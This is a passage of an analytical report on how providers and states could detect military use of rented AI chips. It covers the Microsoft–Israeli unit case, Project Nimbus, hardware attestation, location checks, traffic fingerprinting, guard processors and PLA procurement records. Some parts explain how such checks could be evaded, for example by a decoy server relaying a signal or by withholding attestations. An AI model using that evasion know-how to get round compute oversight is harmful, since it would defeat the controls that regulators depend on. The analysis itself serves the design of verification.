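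Detection by the provider worked poorly in this case. The customer was openly military, its use had risen enormously, and some of Microsoft's engineers were reportedly in daily contact with the unit, yet Microsoft acted only after other people had told reporters what was in the files. A provider would have none of these advantages with a small military customer hidden behind a shell company.

Some of the failure may have been organisational, as staff in Microsoft's Israeli sales office may have known some of what headquarters couldn't see. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, from May 2026, reports that headquarters then investigated other Israeli units' use of Microsoft's systems, and whether its Israeli managers had been open about it. The head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, and several managers in its governance department left.

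#### Developments since

Covington finished its work without changing its factual findings. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* adds that the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) notes that the summary does not specify exactly what the military stored or how it used the data, and does not mention the departures in Israel.

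Microsoft promised five changes, none of which involves reading customers' content. It will review national security contracts more carefully before signing them, and reassess how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries. It will also periodically review its policies as conflicts or projects change, give staff more guidance, and let them report concerns anonymously through a channel called Trusted Technology Review. The reporting channel may be the most useful for detection, since Microsoft employees reportedly guessed what the audio files were.

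Disabling the services doesn't seem to have ended the work. Microsoft cites public reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor. Globes reports estimates that defence units have since moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple applications such as desktop software. The ministry's contract with Microsoft is due for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly want to continue on a smaller scale. Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026) reports that the company's standing in Israel is at a low point.

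Lawfare takes the case as a sign that private companies now hold "kill switches" over state surveillance programmes. Microsoft did use one within weeks of the August allegations. But a customer that can move 11,500 terabytes of data to another provider can limit the damage, particularly if the new provider has agreed by contract not to cut off service.

### Project Nimbus

Amazon and Google supply cloud services to the Israeli government and military under Project Nimbus, a contract signed in 2021 and worth $1.2 billion. The Wire, republishing an investigation based on Israeli Finance Ministry documents, reports that the contract contains two unusual demands. The companies may not restrict how Israel uses their products, even if the use breaches their terms of service, and they must secretly notify Israel if a foreign court orders them to hand over its data.

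The Intercept (2024) found similar language in the Israeli government's own published overview of the contract. According to the overview, Israel had adjusted the winning companies' service agreements, and the adjusted terms "are the only terms that shall apply". A Google spokesperson disputed the implication, telling The Intercept that the company had been clear about which terms of service and acceptable use policy govern the contract and that nothing had changed, but declined to respond to the contract language.

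If the reported terms are accurate, they weaken verification in two ways. A provider that can't act on a violation has little reason to look for one and some reason to avoid finding one. The notification clause would also alert customers to investigations that a foreign court wanted to keep secret, giving them time to move or delete data.

Amazon's work for the Israeli military illustrates the first problem. The New Arab's *Israel uploaded 3.5m images of Palestinians to Amazon facial recognition system*, summarising a Guardian investigation, says that in early 2024 an Israeli military department uploaded the photographs to Amazon's cloud and told Amazon it intended to analyse them with Rekognition, its image-recognition service. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, responded that it had no "visibility" into the workloads its customers store.

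That may be true of what Amazon's staff look at, but Rekognition is a managed service, and Amazon's software has to decode a photograph before it can compare the face in it with others. Amazon's policy and contracts are therefore more of an obstacle to inspection than its technology. According to the Guardian, the customer had announced the intended use, so Amazon did not need to inspect anything to learn it.

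Inspecting the photographs might not have revealed much more. The Times of Israel's *IDF uploaded millions of photos of Palestinians* says that the military was reportedly using the software early in the war both to find the 251 hostages and to identify suspected militants. Both searches perform the same operation on the same kind of picture. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to know who was being searched for and what happened after a match.

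### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed publicly about whether a model developer could set any limits on military use. Anthropic had supplied Claude for classified networks, and the Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to accept any lawful use. In a statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to give up two exceptions, one for mass surveillance of people in the United States and one for fully autonomous weapons.

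The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep its products out of contractors' work for the Pentagon. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

The Pentagon argued that the law already limits what it may do, and that a supplier shouldn't get a veto over military decisions. Amodei answered that today's models aren't reliable enough to control weapons without human oversight, and that the law has not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible. Both sides had a point. An army can't easily plan around a supplier that may withdraw a tool in the middle of an operation, and a promise to obey the law adds no protection where the law sets no limits.

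Neither exception would be easy to verify, even for someone who could read every prompt. A request to identify the vehicles in a video frame looks the same whether or not an officer must approve the strike that follows. On a classified network, the developer may not see the request at all. OpenAI, which reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time, said that its models would run only in the cloud, with its safety software in place and security-cleared OpenAI staff involved. That would let OpenAI see something of how the military uses the models, which it could not do if a copy were installed on a drone.

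The dispute also shows what a provider risks by insisting on limits. Microsoft lost some business from a foreign ministry, whereas Anthropic faced exclusion by its own government, which also regulates it. Other providers might reasonably respond by writing vaguer terms.

### Privacy and confidentiality

There are strong reasons not to inspect content, and they apply to far more customers than the few who are hiding military work. Hospitals and law firms have legal duties of confidentiality. Inspection could reveal a start-up's work to a competitor if its provider also sells a rival AI product. Anyone who can read the data of all a provider's customers also becomes an obvious target for spies and blackmailers. Foreign governments would assume, probably correctly, that American agencies can obtain whatever an American provider reads.

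Smith also gives a commercial reason, which is that customers pay for services they trust. If providers began reading files routinely, the customers with the most to hide would be the first to encrypt everything or move to raw machines, leaving inspectors to read the files of honest customers.

The Microsoft case complicates this argument because protecting the customer's privacy conflicted with protecting other people's. Smith describes the ban on mass surveillance and the refusal to read customers' content as expressions of the same right. But the content was reportedly other people's phone calls. Microsoft's promise not to read it protected the army's confidentiality but not the people the army had recorded, who were not Microsoft's customers and had no contract to invoke.

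One response is to inspect only customers whom other evidence already makes suspect. In the false-alarm example, suppose that identity checks and usage records first narrowed the 100,000 customers to 1,000, of whom 50 were military. The same test would flag about 49 of those 50 and about 29 of the other 950, so roughly 63% of the flags would be right. The remaining 99,000 customers would not be tested, but they would include the other 50 military customers, whose paperwork was clean and whose bills were modest.

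Providers could also use automated summaries. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Clio, an Anthropic system in which a model summarises conversations, groups similar ones and removes identifying details, so that analysts see topics and totals instead of individual chats. With a similar system, a provider could learn that an account had translated 40,000 intercepted calls without any person seeing the calls. But software would still read every call, and customers would have to trust the provider not to widen the list of topics later. The method also needs readable content, so it works for hosted models and some managed platforms but not for encrypted raw machines.

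Legal process would let a judge, rather than the provider, decide whether to inspect a customer's files. An investigator would present evidence of a violation, and the judge could order the provider to preserve or disclose particular files, much as courts authorise searches of email accounts. This is the best protection against speculative searches, but it requires a suspected breach of the law, and breaching a company's terms of use may not be illegal. Legal process also works poorly across borders. According to +972 Magazine, Israel's Justice Ministry warned before the war that lawsuits abroad could force cloud companies to hand over Israel's data. The reported Nimbus notification clause would alert Israel to such an order.

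A provider can also ask the customer to explain how it uses the service, as Microsoft did with the ministry. This requires no secret access, and the customer can choose what to reveal. A farming company, for example, could quickly clear itself by showing a few hundred of the wheat photographs it used. To check that the company had used those photographs, the provider would need a trustworthy record linking them to the job that ran on the chips.

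## Evidence from the hardware

Hardware could supply such a record. AI chips can sign statements about themselves, and equipment around them can keep fingerprints of the data that enters and leaves. Some of these mechanisms are already on sale, while others exist only as designs:

| Mechanism | What goes in | What comes out | What the checker must trust | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
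| Location check | A timed exchange of signals between a chip and a known server | A maximum distance from that server | The secrecy of the chip's key, the server's clock | In use, at low precision |
| Attestation | Measurements of the chip's firmware and settings | A signed statement, then a pass or fail | The chip maker | On sale |
| Confidential computing | Encrypted code and data | Encrypted results and a signed statement about the code | The chip maker, the chip's resistance to attack | On sale, mostly for small jobs |
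| Traffic recording and re-running | All data crossing the data centre's boundary | Fingerprints, then a verdict on a random sample | Guards, cabling, the checker's own computers | Prototypes of some parts, no complete system |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Everything entering or leaving the chip | Signed claims, or a refusal to run | A guard processor and its sealed case | Proposal |

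### Checking where a chip is

A location check starts from a landmark, a server whose position the checker knows. The landmark sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the landmark times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so the time puts a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a landmark in Singapore gets a correct reply from a chip after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km away. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore, because a signal would need at least 17 milliseconds for the round trip. It could still be in Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta or Bangkok, which are all within a 1,500 km circle around Singapore. A second landmark elsewhere gives a second circle, and the chip must be where the two overlap.

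Network congestion or a slow chip can only make the chip look farther away than it is. A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one doesn't prove that smugglers have moved it. A smuggler could leave a decoy computer in Singapore, but without the chip's key the decoy would have to forward the number to Shenzhen and wait for the signature. The checker could tighten the limit to 1,000 km by assuming that signals travel at their speed in optical fibre, about two-thirds of the speed of light, but a smuggler with a faster radio link could get around that limit.

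Ansari cites an estimate that the method's network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Nvidia's version times signals between the chips and the company's own servers. Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip-tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025) reports that the software infers a chip's country or region without any change to the chip. That is about as accurate as guessing a location from an internet address, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*.

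### Nvidia's fleet tracking

The software is now part of Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service. A data centre operator installs a small program on each server, and the program sends readings to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia announced the service in December 2025 as optional, and said that its chips contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service has since become less optional. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, relaying a Bloomberg report of November 2026, says that providers in the region must enrol to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Partners get preferred access to chips, which is a strong incentive to enrol while chips are scarce. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require every neocloud outside the United States to use the service. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls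 a day before Huang's testimony* quotes Nvidia as saying that customers can use the service to prove the "identity and location" of their chips in audits by BIS. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that Nvidia gave neither a timetable nor a method for the location checks.

The program still covers relatively few chips. Nvidia says the total is more than 100,000, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that Tencent alone has a deal with Oracle to lease 100,000 in Southeast Asia. Operators also install the program themselves, so a dishonest one could leave it off some servers. To notice the omission, Nvidia or BIS would have to compare the enrolled chips with sales records or visit the site. Nvidia says it will continue to check customers' sites after shipment.

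Even perfect coverage would not reveal who is using the chips. The landmark times a signal between itself and the chip, so the measurement does not involve the customer's connection. An engineer in Beijing can rent a server in Malaysia, and a location check will correctly place it in Malaysia. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, has reportedly discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe. If the deal went ahead, a location check would place all the chips in Europe, where they are supposed to be.

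The other readings don't help much with this. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists such details as each chip's serial number, the server's public internet address and the amount of memory in use. The machine details include no field for the tenant's name or the content of its jobs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has defended the company's dealings with Megaspeed, a customer suspected of diverting chips to China, by saying that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its deployed chips. A correct count would rebut an accusation of smuggling, but it wouldn't show who was renting the chips from Megaspeed.

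In enforcing the remote access rule, fleet tracking is more useful for showing BIS where to investigate. If BIS knows which building holds 5,000 advanced chips, it knows whose customer records to demand.

### Proving what a chip is running

Attestation gives a checker better evidence than a serial number reported by the operator's software. According to Ansari, an H100 has secret keys fused into it at the factory and checks the signature on its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, before starting up.

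Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence uses this kind of system. The program on the server collects measurements of the chip's firmware and settings, signed with the chip's certificate. Nvidia's attestation service compares them with reference values created when the company built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The checks run daily or on demand, but only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so a provider whose chips are all H100s can enrol but will not receive them. A pass means that the chip is a genuine Nvidia product with unaltered firmware, but it does not show whether the chip is being used for military work.

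Proving which program a customer is running requires confidential computing, which runs the job in a sealed area of the processor and encrypts its memory, which can stop the provider from reading it. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, explains that this also lets an outsider verify the code inside. The outsider checks a signed statement that can include a hash of the program, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. Changing one character of the program changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the program from the hash.

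The sealed area is usually used to keep a customer's data private. The customer checks the signed statement before sending the key that decrypts the data. The same feature that could prove to an inspector what ran also keeps out the server's operating system and even the provider that owns the hardware. An army hiding its work would use the sealed area for privacy and withhold the signed statement from inspectors.

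A provider could respond by renting sealed machines only to customers who share their signed statements. This would be less intrusive than reading files, since a hospital could prove which program it ran without disclosing patient records. But the provider would also need to know what the program does, and it can't learn that from a hash of unfamiliar code.

This could be very useful to an honest customer. The farming company that wants to show it trained a model on photographs of wheat could agree with the provider on a training program that hashes every photograph it reads and includes the list of hashes in its signed output. The statement would then show that the approved program ran, and the list would identify the 200,000 photographs it read. The provider could pick 300 entries at random, and the company would hand over the matching photographs. If 1% of the training photographs showed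 tanks, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

That is close to the best evidence hardware can offer, and it is very good evidence about one run. It doesn't cover what the company trained last month or on another provider's chips, and it doesn't show whether the buyer of a vehicle detector is a traffic agency or an artillery unit.

The technology is also not quite ready for this. In April 2026, Ansari rated it as still needing research before regulators could rely on it for AI chips, partly because Nvidia's confidential computing did not yet work across several chips. Intel's documentation lists attestation for several H100 or B200 chips together, so the technology may work for the eight-chip server in the target-recognition example. A training run on thousands of chips is much harder to seal.

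Trust is a bigger problem between rivals. Nvidia designs the chip and its firmware, sets the reference values and runs the service that issues the pass. BIS might accept that arrangement, but the Chinese government would have little reason to. Researchers also repeatedly broke SGX, Intel's earlier version of the sealed area, with attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt, and a provider that wants to attack a chip has physical access to it. Aarne would combine attestation with tamper-evident cameras and access records to cover a whole data centre, but says that this still needs research and common standards.

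### Recording traffic and re-running a sample

Another approach leaves the chips alone and monitors the cables. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, design a gateway for agreements between states that don't trust each other's electronics. The operator of a data centre has declared its jobs, and a foreign inspector wants to know whether the declaration is complete. The check would work as follows:

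1. Every cable between the data centre and the outside world passes through the gateway.
2. The gateway rewrites the parts of each data packet where the operator could hide messages, and hashes the contents.
3. The inspector receives only the hashes. A glass splitter sends the operator an identical copy, so the operator can confirm that nothing else is leaking out.
4. The operator keeps the original data.
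5. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The operator must put the matching data into a sealed facility, which re-runs the job and compares the result with what the gateway recorded.

A file fails the check if it is missing or doesn't match its hash. The inspector doesn't need to examine much, because the chance of catching a cheat depends on the number of samples, not the size of the data centre. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random samples find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 0.1% false records, 3,200 samples give a 96% chance.

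Sampling is less likely to catch a small military job. A job that uses eight chips for a week takes up about 0.015% of a year's work in a data centre with 1,000 chips. If records were proportional to chip time, an inspector who checked 3,200 samples would have only a 39% chance of hitting a false declaration of that job, and would need about 21,000 for a 96% chance. In practice the job's share of the traffic could be much smaller, since training exchanges little data with the outside while it runs. Cankaya and colleagues' design assumes a data centre that mainly answers customers' requests to language models.

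*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how the sealed facility could work. The facility would be inside the operator's data centre, cut off from other networks, and contain at least three small clusters of computers. The operator, the inspector and a third party would each trust a different cluster. Every cluster would examine the same sample, and the facility would release a verdict only if the clusters agreed.

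The inspector might distrust even the AI chips in its own cluster, because they are too complicated to check for sabotage. A much simpler device would therefore give those chips a job's inputs but withhold the operator's declared result. A sabotaged chip couldn't copy an answer it had never received, so it could match the declared result only by doing the calculation.

The system doesn't require both sides to trust any one chip, but both must trust the physical arrangements. Guards must keep out hidden transmitters, inspectors must check that every cable passes through a recorder, and both must be able to examine the glass splitters. Cankaya hopes to keep the system's cost below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%.

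Nobody has built the complete system, but some parts have prototypes. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration gateway in a few months. Researchers at Rice University reprogrammed a network switch to remove hidden messages from traffic. A system called Verde has made different Nvidia chips produce exactly the same output from a language model. Without this, tiny rounding differences could look like cheating. Faults will still happen, and Cankaya warns that the two sides would need to agree on a procedure for telling them from fraud. The agreement would soon collapse if every software error counted as a violation, but operators could cheat with little risk if they were allowed to blame every mismatch on a fault.

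Checking hashes is harder when computing power is rented commercially than when a state runs its own data centre. Somebody must produce the original data for the hash the inspector picks, and a customer on a bare-metal server may hold the only keys. The provider's contracts would have to require customers to keep their data and keys, and to surrender them to the sealed facility when asked. If a customer had closed its account and disappeared, the check would fail and the inspector would have nobody to question.

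The gateway paper leaves others to judge whether a declared job is permitted. Under Cankaya's draft, software in the sealed facility would read the sampled data and look for forbidden uses, so it could find pictures of tanks without any inspector seeing the rest of the collection. Cankaya concedes that a job's intended purpose "can be hard to define programmatically", and proposes keeping the records so that better software can examine them again years later. That should worry a cheat, who can't know what future software will find. But if the drone company truthfully declares that it is training a vehicle detector, every hash will match and every re-run will succeed, no matter when the checks are done.

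### A guard processor beside the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would build compliance checks into the hardware. A small guard processor would sit with the AI chip in a tamper-resistant case and monitor everything going in and out. If somebody opened the case, the processor would wipe its secret keys, and it could blow tiny fuses to disable the chip permanently. The guarantees are called flexible because the rules are software, so the parties could change them after the chips had been sold.

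In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) distinguish two ways of using the processor. A processor used for verification would produce signed claims, for instance about how much computing a training run used or whether the run included a certain kind of data. The owner could stop providing these claims at any time, and other parties would then have to respond by imposing sanctions or refusing further sales. A processor used for enforcement would block computations directly. It could block large training runs that lacked authorisation, allow only programs on an approved list, or shut down a chip that was too far from a landmark.

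Enforcement could also use an operating licence that an outside authority has to renew, which is the option that best fits military renting. If investigators found that a provider in Malaysia was serving a missile laboratory, the authority could decline to renew the licence, and the provider's chips would stop working. But the evidence would still have come from the investigators, and the shutdown would also affect the provider's other customers.

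A state would accept such a device only if it was sure a rival hadn't planted a backdoor in it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs could each make a guard processor and that the chip would work only when both gave the same output. They would also have inspectors take apart or test a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors sampled one device in 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one from a batch of 1,000 sabotaged devices. That is a useful deterrent against large-scale sabotage, but one compromised device might be enough to steal a model.

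All this remains a proposal. Ansari reports that the designers are confident some version is feasible, but that strong physical protection could take several years to develop. Nobody has published how much passing all of a chip's data through a second processor would slow the chip. Chips that providers already own don't have the device. Aarne and Petrie accept that people could probably get small amounts of computing outside the system, but argue that the system could still govern the most powerful models. They are probably right about those models, but many military jobs need only small amounts of computing.

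### Military use of civilian chips

Aarne and Petrie also consider how guard processors could be applied directly to military AI. They start with places and machines that a state has already identified as sensitive. A military data centre could stay cut off from outside networks and release only short signed statements that it was complying with an agreement. A drone could carry a guard processor to show that the drone was set up to require human approval before an attack.

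They call the idea of putting a guard processor in drones quite speculative. Somebody would first have to turn a promise about human control into a rule that a processor can check. The guard processor would also have to be built into the drone so that an army couldn't replace it with an ordinary chip when war broke out, and other states would need to confirm this without learning the drone's other secrets.

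Such checks would not show whether an army was doing the same work on civilian chips. Aarne and Petrie find it hard to predict how much this would worry states. Governments might trust their intelligence services to find the important military sites, and then they would not need to monitor civilian computing. But some dangerous work may not depend on easily found sites, and an army could repurpose civilian drones.

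Aarne and Petrie think that if nearly all civilian chips carried guard processors, the processors might support a claim that nobody was using those chips for certain risky work. In their example, a fairly simple program could look for dangerous types of biological data and block training on them outside controlled facilities. This is promising because such data is dangerous whoever holds it, but few military jobs involve data like that. A filter that blocked pictures of tanks would also stop a museum from cataloguing its collection and a news agency from checking war footage, and it would not detect an army running its payroll.

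A more ambitious idea is for the chip to detect military work and lock itself. Aarne and Petrie doubt that this is practical. They write that it is hard for a chip even to determine whether it is controlling a drone, much less whether the drone "is dropping packages or bombs". The chip receives camera images and position readings and sends out steering commands, and this data is much the same for a delivery drone as for one carrying bombs until the drone releases its load.

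They argue more generally that harmful intent isn't a property of a computation. As with tests of a server's security, harmful and harmless uses differ in what somebody does with the results, usually after the chip has finished. This applies to every mechanism in the table at the start of this section, and would still apply if chips were faster or better protected.

Aarne and Petrie mention that a trusted third party could get around the problem by telling the guard processor about the circumstances of a job. They observe that the third party would have great power, since it would in effect decide which computations could run. It would also need evidence about the customer from somewhere other than the chip, such as a contract with an army or testimony from an employee.

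## Procurement records, leaks and intelligence

Military units publish requests for many of the things they buy. When they request rented chips, outsiders can learn about it without the provider's help, and may also learn what the chips are for. Most published research concerns China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) and the universities that work with it, which post thousands of requests and contract results online.

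### From a tender to a finding

Researchers begin by gathering notices from procurement websites and commercial databases. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to select the requests from a larger set, had a model translate them, and read many of them by hand. They think the PLA published such specific requests partly to attract bids from commercial firms outside the traditional defence industry. The collection contains no classified documents, so it probably leaves out the most sensitive work.

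The next step is to search the notices for chips. Some buyers name a model, such as Nvidia's A100, while others list specifications that only certain chips meet. Buyers can also hide the chip inside another product. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), which summarises a study by a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, describes military units that wanted Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands. In the records, such a deal looks like a purchase of domestic equipment.

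Researchers also have to decide whether the buyer is military, which is easy for an army unit but harder for a university. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military* (June 2026) counted universities under US trade restrictions and the "Seven Sons of National Defence", an elite group that supports the PLA. It also counted universities that had signed agreements, done joint research or shared technology with the military or the defence industry, but not those that had only hosted military visits or recruiters. This is a sensible place to draw the line, but it treats a whole university as one buyer. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists equipment for medical AI at Peking University, whose ties to the defence industry it describes as indirect.

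Finally, researchers have to work out how far each deal got. A request shows only that a buyer wanted the chips, and an award shows that a supplier agreed to provide them. In 2024 Zhejiang Lab, a state research institute, published a plan to spend 184,000 yuan (about $26,000) on Amazon's cloud. Reuters' *List of Chinese entities who have turned to the cloud* reports that the institute later said it had not made the purchase.

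Awards are better evidence. Chinese law requires public buyers to check that a supplier can fulfil an order before they announce the winner, according to Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (November 2026). But an award doesn't prove delivery. In October 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the Seven Sons, named a supplier for two H200 chips. The university did not state in its notice whether the chips had arrived or where they came from, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier* (2026).

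For physical chips, trade data can sometimes fill this gap. C4ADS searched more than 100,000 procurement documents for restricted chips and used trade records to find a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing servers containing such chips from Taiwan. But no goods cross a border when a university rents chip time, so the best proof of delivery is usually in the provider's usage records.

### What the 2026 reviews found

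WireScreen's study covered more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 named a particular AI chip. The A100, which the United States barred from China in October 2022, appeared in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. Some of the A100 records may predate the ban, but requests for all four models continued after the United States restricted them.

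The study's procurement records show that suppliers agreed to deliver, but not that they did, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). John Costello, who wrote the study, therefore went further than the records when he told reporters that it showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. One supplier, Sitonholy, won a bid in 2022 to provide data-processing accelerators to a PLA cyber unit. The Wire China found no record of whether it fulfilled the contract, but the US Commerce Department sanctioned the company in 2024 for acquiring American items to support the PLA's modernisation. The department therefore presumably had other evidence that the company was a real supply route.

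The records are most valuable for showing what the computing power is meant to do. In January 2024 a PLA cyber unit asked for four servers with A100 chips and required them to run hashcat, a password-cracking program. Legitimate security testers use hashcat too, but a military cyber unit's order for servers to run it indicates their purpose much more clearly than a power reading would. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports another request, from May 2025, in which a PLA laboratory sought sixteen H100s for modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics.

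Bloomberg's reporters found at least seven defence-linked universities seeking H200s, and more than 25 universities and laboratories using or seeking older Nvidia chips. They found no evidence of export violations and couldn't tell whether any of the seven had obtained H200s. In many cases the buyer wanted only a single eight-chip server.

In July 2026 The Wire China compared Nvidia's public list of more than 120 Chinese partner companies with WireScreen's procurement database. At least 23 partners had won bids since 2022 to supply subsidiaries of sanctioned defence contractors, buyers whose names the authorities had redacted, or organisations on the US Entity List for their ties to China's military. The average contract was worth about 1.7 million yuan ($250,000). The records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products. Nvidia replied that any company may join its partner network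 and that joining "does not mean they receive products from us".

The same investigation shows how to trace a renamed or newly formed supplier. Rithmax, an Nvidia partner, had registered telephone numbers that subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur also used. At least 22 inventors on Rithmax's patent applications shared names with inventors at an Inspur subsidiary. These links don't prove common ownership, and a standard know-your-customer form wouldn't cover them, but a provider could use the same public records to check a customer it has doubts about.

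### Rentals in the records

Most of these findings concern purchases. McFaul and Bresnick found that the PLA most often tried to get American computing power by acquiring chips directly, though several requests were for cloud access. The clearest rental cases had reached different stages:

| Customer | What it wanted to rent | Furthest stage on record |
|---|---|---|
| PLA unit, July 2024 | 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier with Nvidia V100 or A100 chips | Request |
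| PLA Joint Logistics Support Force | GPU time worth 20 million yuan | Award |
| Beihang University's cyber school, December 2025 | Computing power at the level of the H200 | Request |
| Northwestern Polytechnical's cyber school, January 2026 | Two servers with eight H200s each, for seven months | Award |
| A Northwestern Polytechnical institute, April 2026 | At least 24 A100s for structural and fluid simulations | Award |

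The logistics force awarded its contract to Paratera, a Chinese company that resells computing time. WireScreen presents the contract as a gap in enforcement because the chips stay in a Chinese data centre and the military sends jobs to them, so there is no shipment to intercept. A Chinese university's supplier listed H800 time at 10 yuan per chip-hour in 2026. At that price, 20 million yuan would buy two million chip-hours, or about 230 chips running for a year, which is enough for nearly 1,500 jobs like the target-recognition example. The contract could equally be for hospital records and supply planning, which are also part of a logistics force's work.

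Northwestern Polytechnical's records show why renting is attractive. Its management school agreed to pay 874,700 yuan for two H200s, while its cyber school agreed to pay 882,700 yuan to rent sixteen for seven months. The cyber school wanted them for fine-tuning models and for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. This is probably the same school that Bloomberg had found seeking to rent H200s, so the later Reuters review seems to have found the award that followed that request.

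Reuters found little in the records about where the rented servers were. Baptista (Reuters, 2026), reporting on a Beihang notice of 16 March, wrote that no H200 sales had yet been confirmed under Washington's new policy. The servers that Northwestern Polytechnical rented in January were therefore probably either outside China or fitted with chips that had entered without a licence. An American investigator would need to know which, because a provider outside China may have records that BIS can press it to hand over, whereas a provider in China almost certainly won't cooperate.

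Earlier records show that customers reached American clouds through intermediaries. Reuters' *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI* reviewed more than 50 tenders from the year to August 2024 and found at least 11 state-linked Chinese bodies seeking restricted American technology or cloud services. Four named Amazon's cloud, AWS, which they reached through Chinese resellers. This was legal at the time. The largest request came from an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China, which wanted 500 servers with eight A100s each. A computing centre in Hefei won that contract in April 2024, and the United States put the university on the Entity List the following month.

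One of the 2024 cases shows how researchers who rely on a tender alone could overstate the size of a rental. A vocational college in Fujian paid 85,000 yuan for an AWS account that, according to the tender, would give it access to clusters of more than 4,000 A100s. AWS responded that most of the money went on skills training and that the small cloud portion used no restricted chips.

### Nvidia's reply and the analysts' answer

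Nvidia's main defence is that the quantities are trivial. A spokesperson said it was "silly" to think China's armed forces would depend on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs", and told Bloomberg that China has millions more domestic chips than its military needs. Another spokesperson, John Rizzo, told the New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than the PLA requested.

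Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, accepts that an eight-chip server is on the scale of a research laboratory. But he argues that such a server is enough to adapt one of China's leading open models for autonomous weapons or cyber operations, and that H200s would do this much faster than Chinese chips. Deng's argument is the stronger one. Eight chips are too few to train a leading model from scratch, but many of the military jobs that suit rented computing don't require that.

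Nvidia's point about domestic chips is stronger. Many of the requests McFaul and Bresnick reviewed require domestic technology, and the PLA has awarded contracts to companies that use Huawei's chips. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department official now at the American Enterprise Institute, responds that the PLA still asks for Nvidia because its chips are better and Huawei's are too scarce. The continued requests support his explanation at least in part, since a military buyer wouldn't normally go to the trouble of getting a restricted foreign chip if it could easily buy an equivalent at home.

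Neither side can establish how many chips the PLA uses. The figure of "a few dozen" looks low compared with the more than 540 records that name particular chips, some of which cover several servers, but an unknown share of those deals failed. McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot assess the scale from their documents. Rentals make counting harder because a university and a military unit can use the same chip on the same day.

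### Leaks and satellite images

Journalists and employees can sometimes link a customer to its work when public records don't. Wall Street Journal reporters traced INF Tech's rental in Indonesia, and Microsoft cut off services to an Israeli unit only after leaks described the stored phone calls. Reporters can also check a document by asking the people named in it, which made the Zhejiang Lab and Fujian cases look less serious. But leaks depend on somebody being willing to take a risk, so a lack of leaks about a provider is very weak evidence that it has no military customers, especially in a country that punishes leakers harshly.

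Satellite images don't depend on anyone's cooperation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how an analyst can recognise a large data centre by its substations, rows of backup generators and cooling equipment. Repeated images show how fast a site is growing and can expose false claims. In April 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was apparently still unfinished in August.

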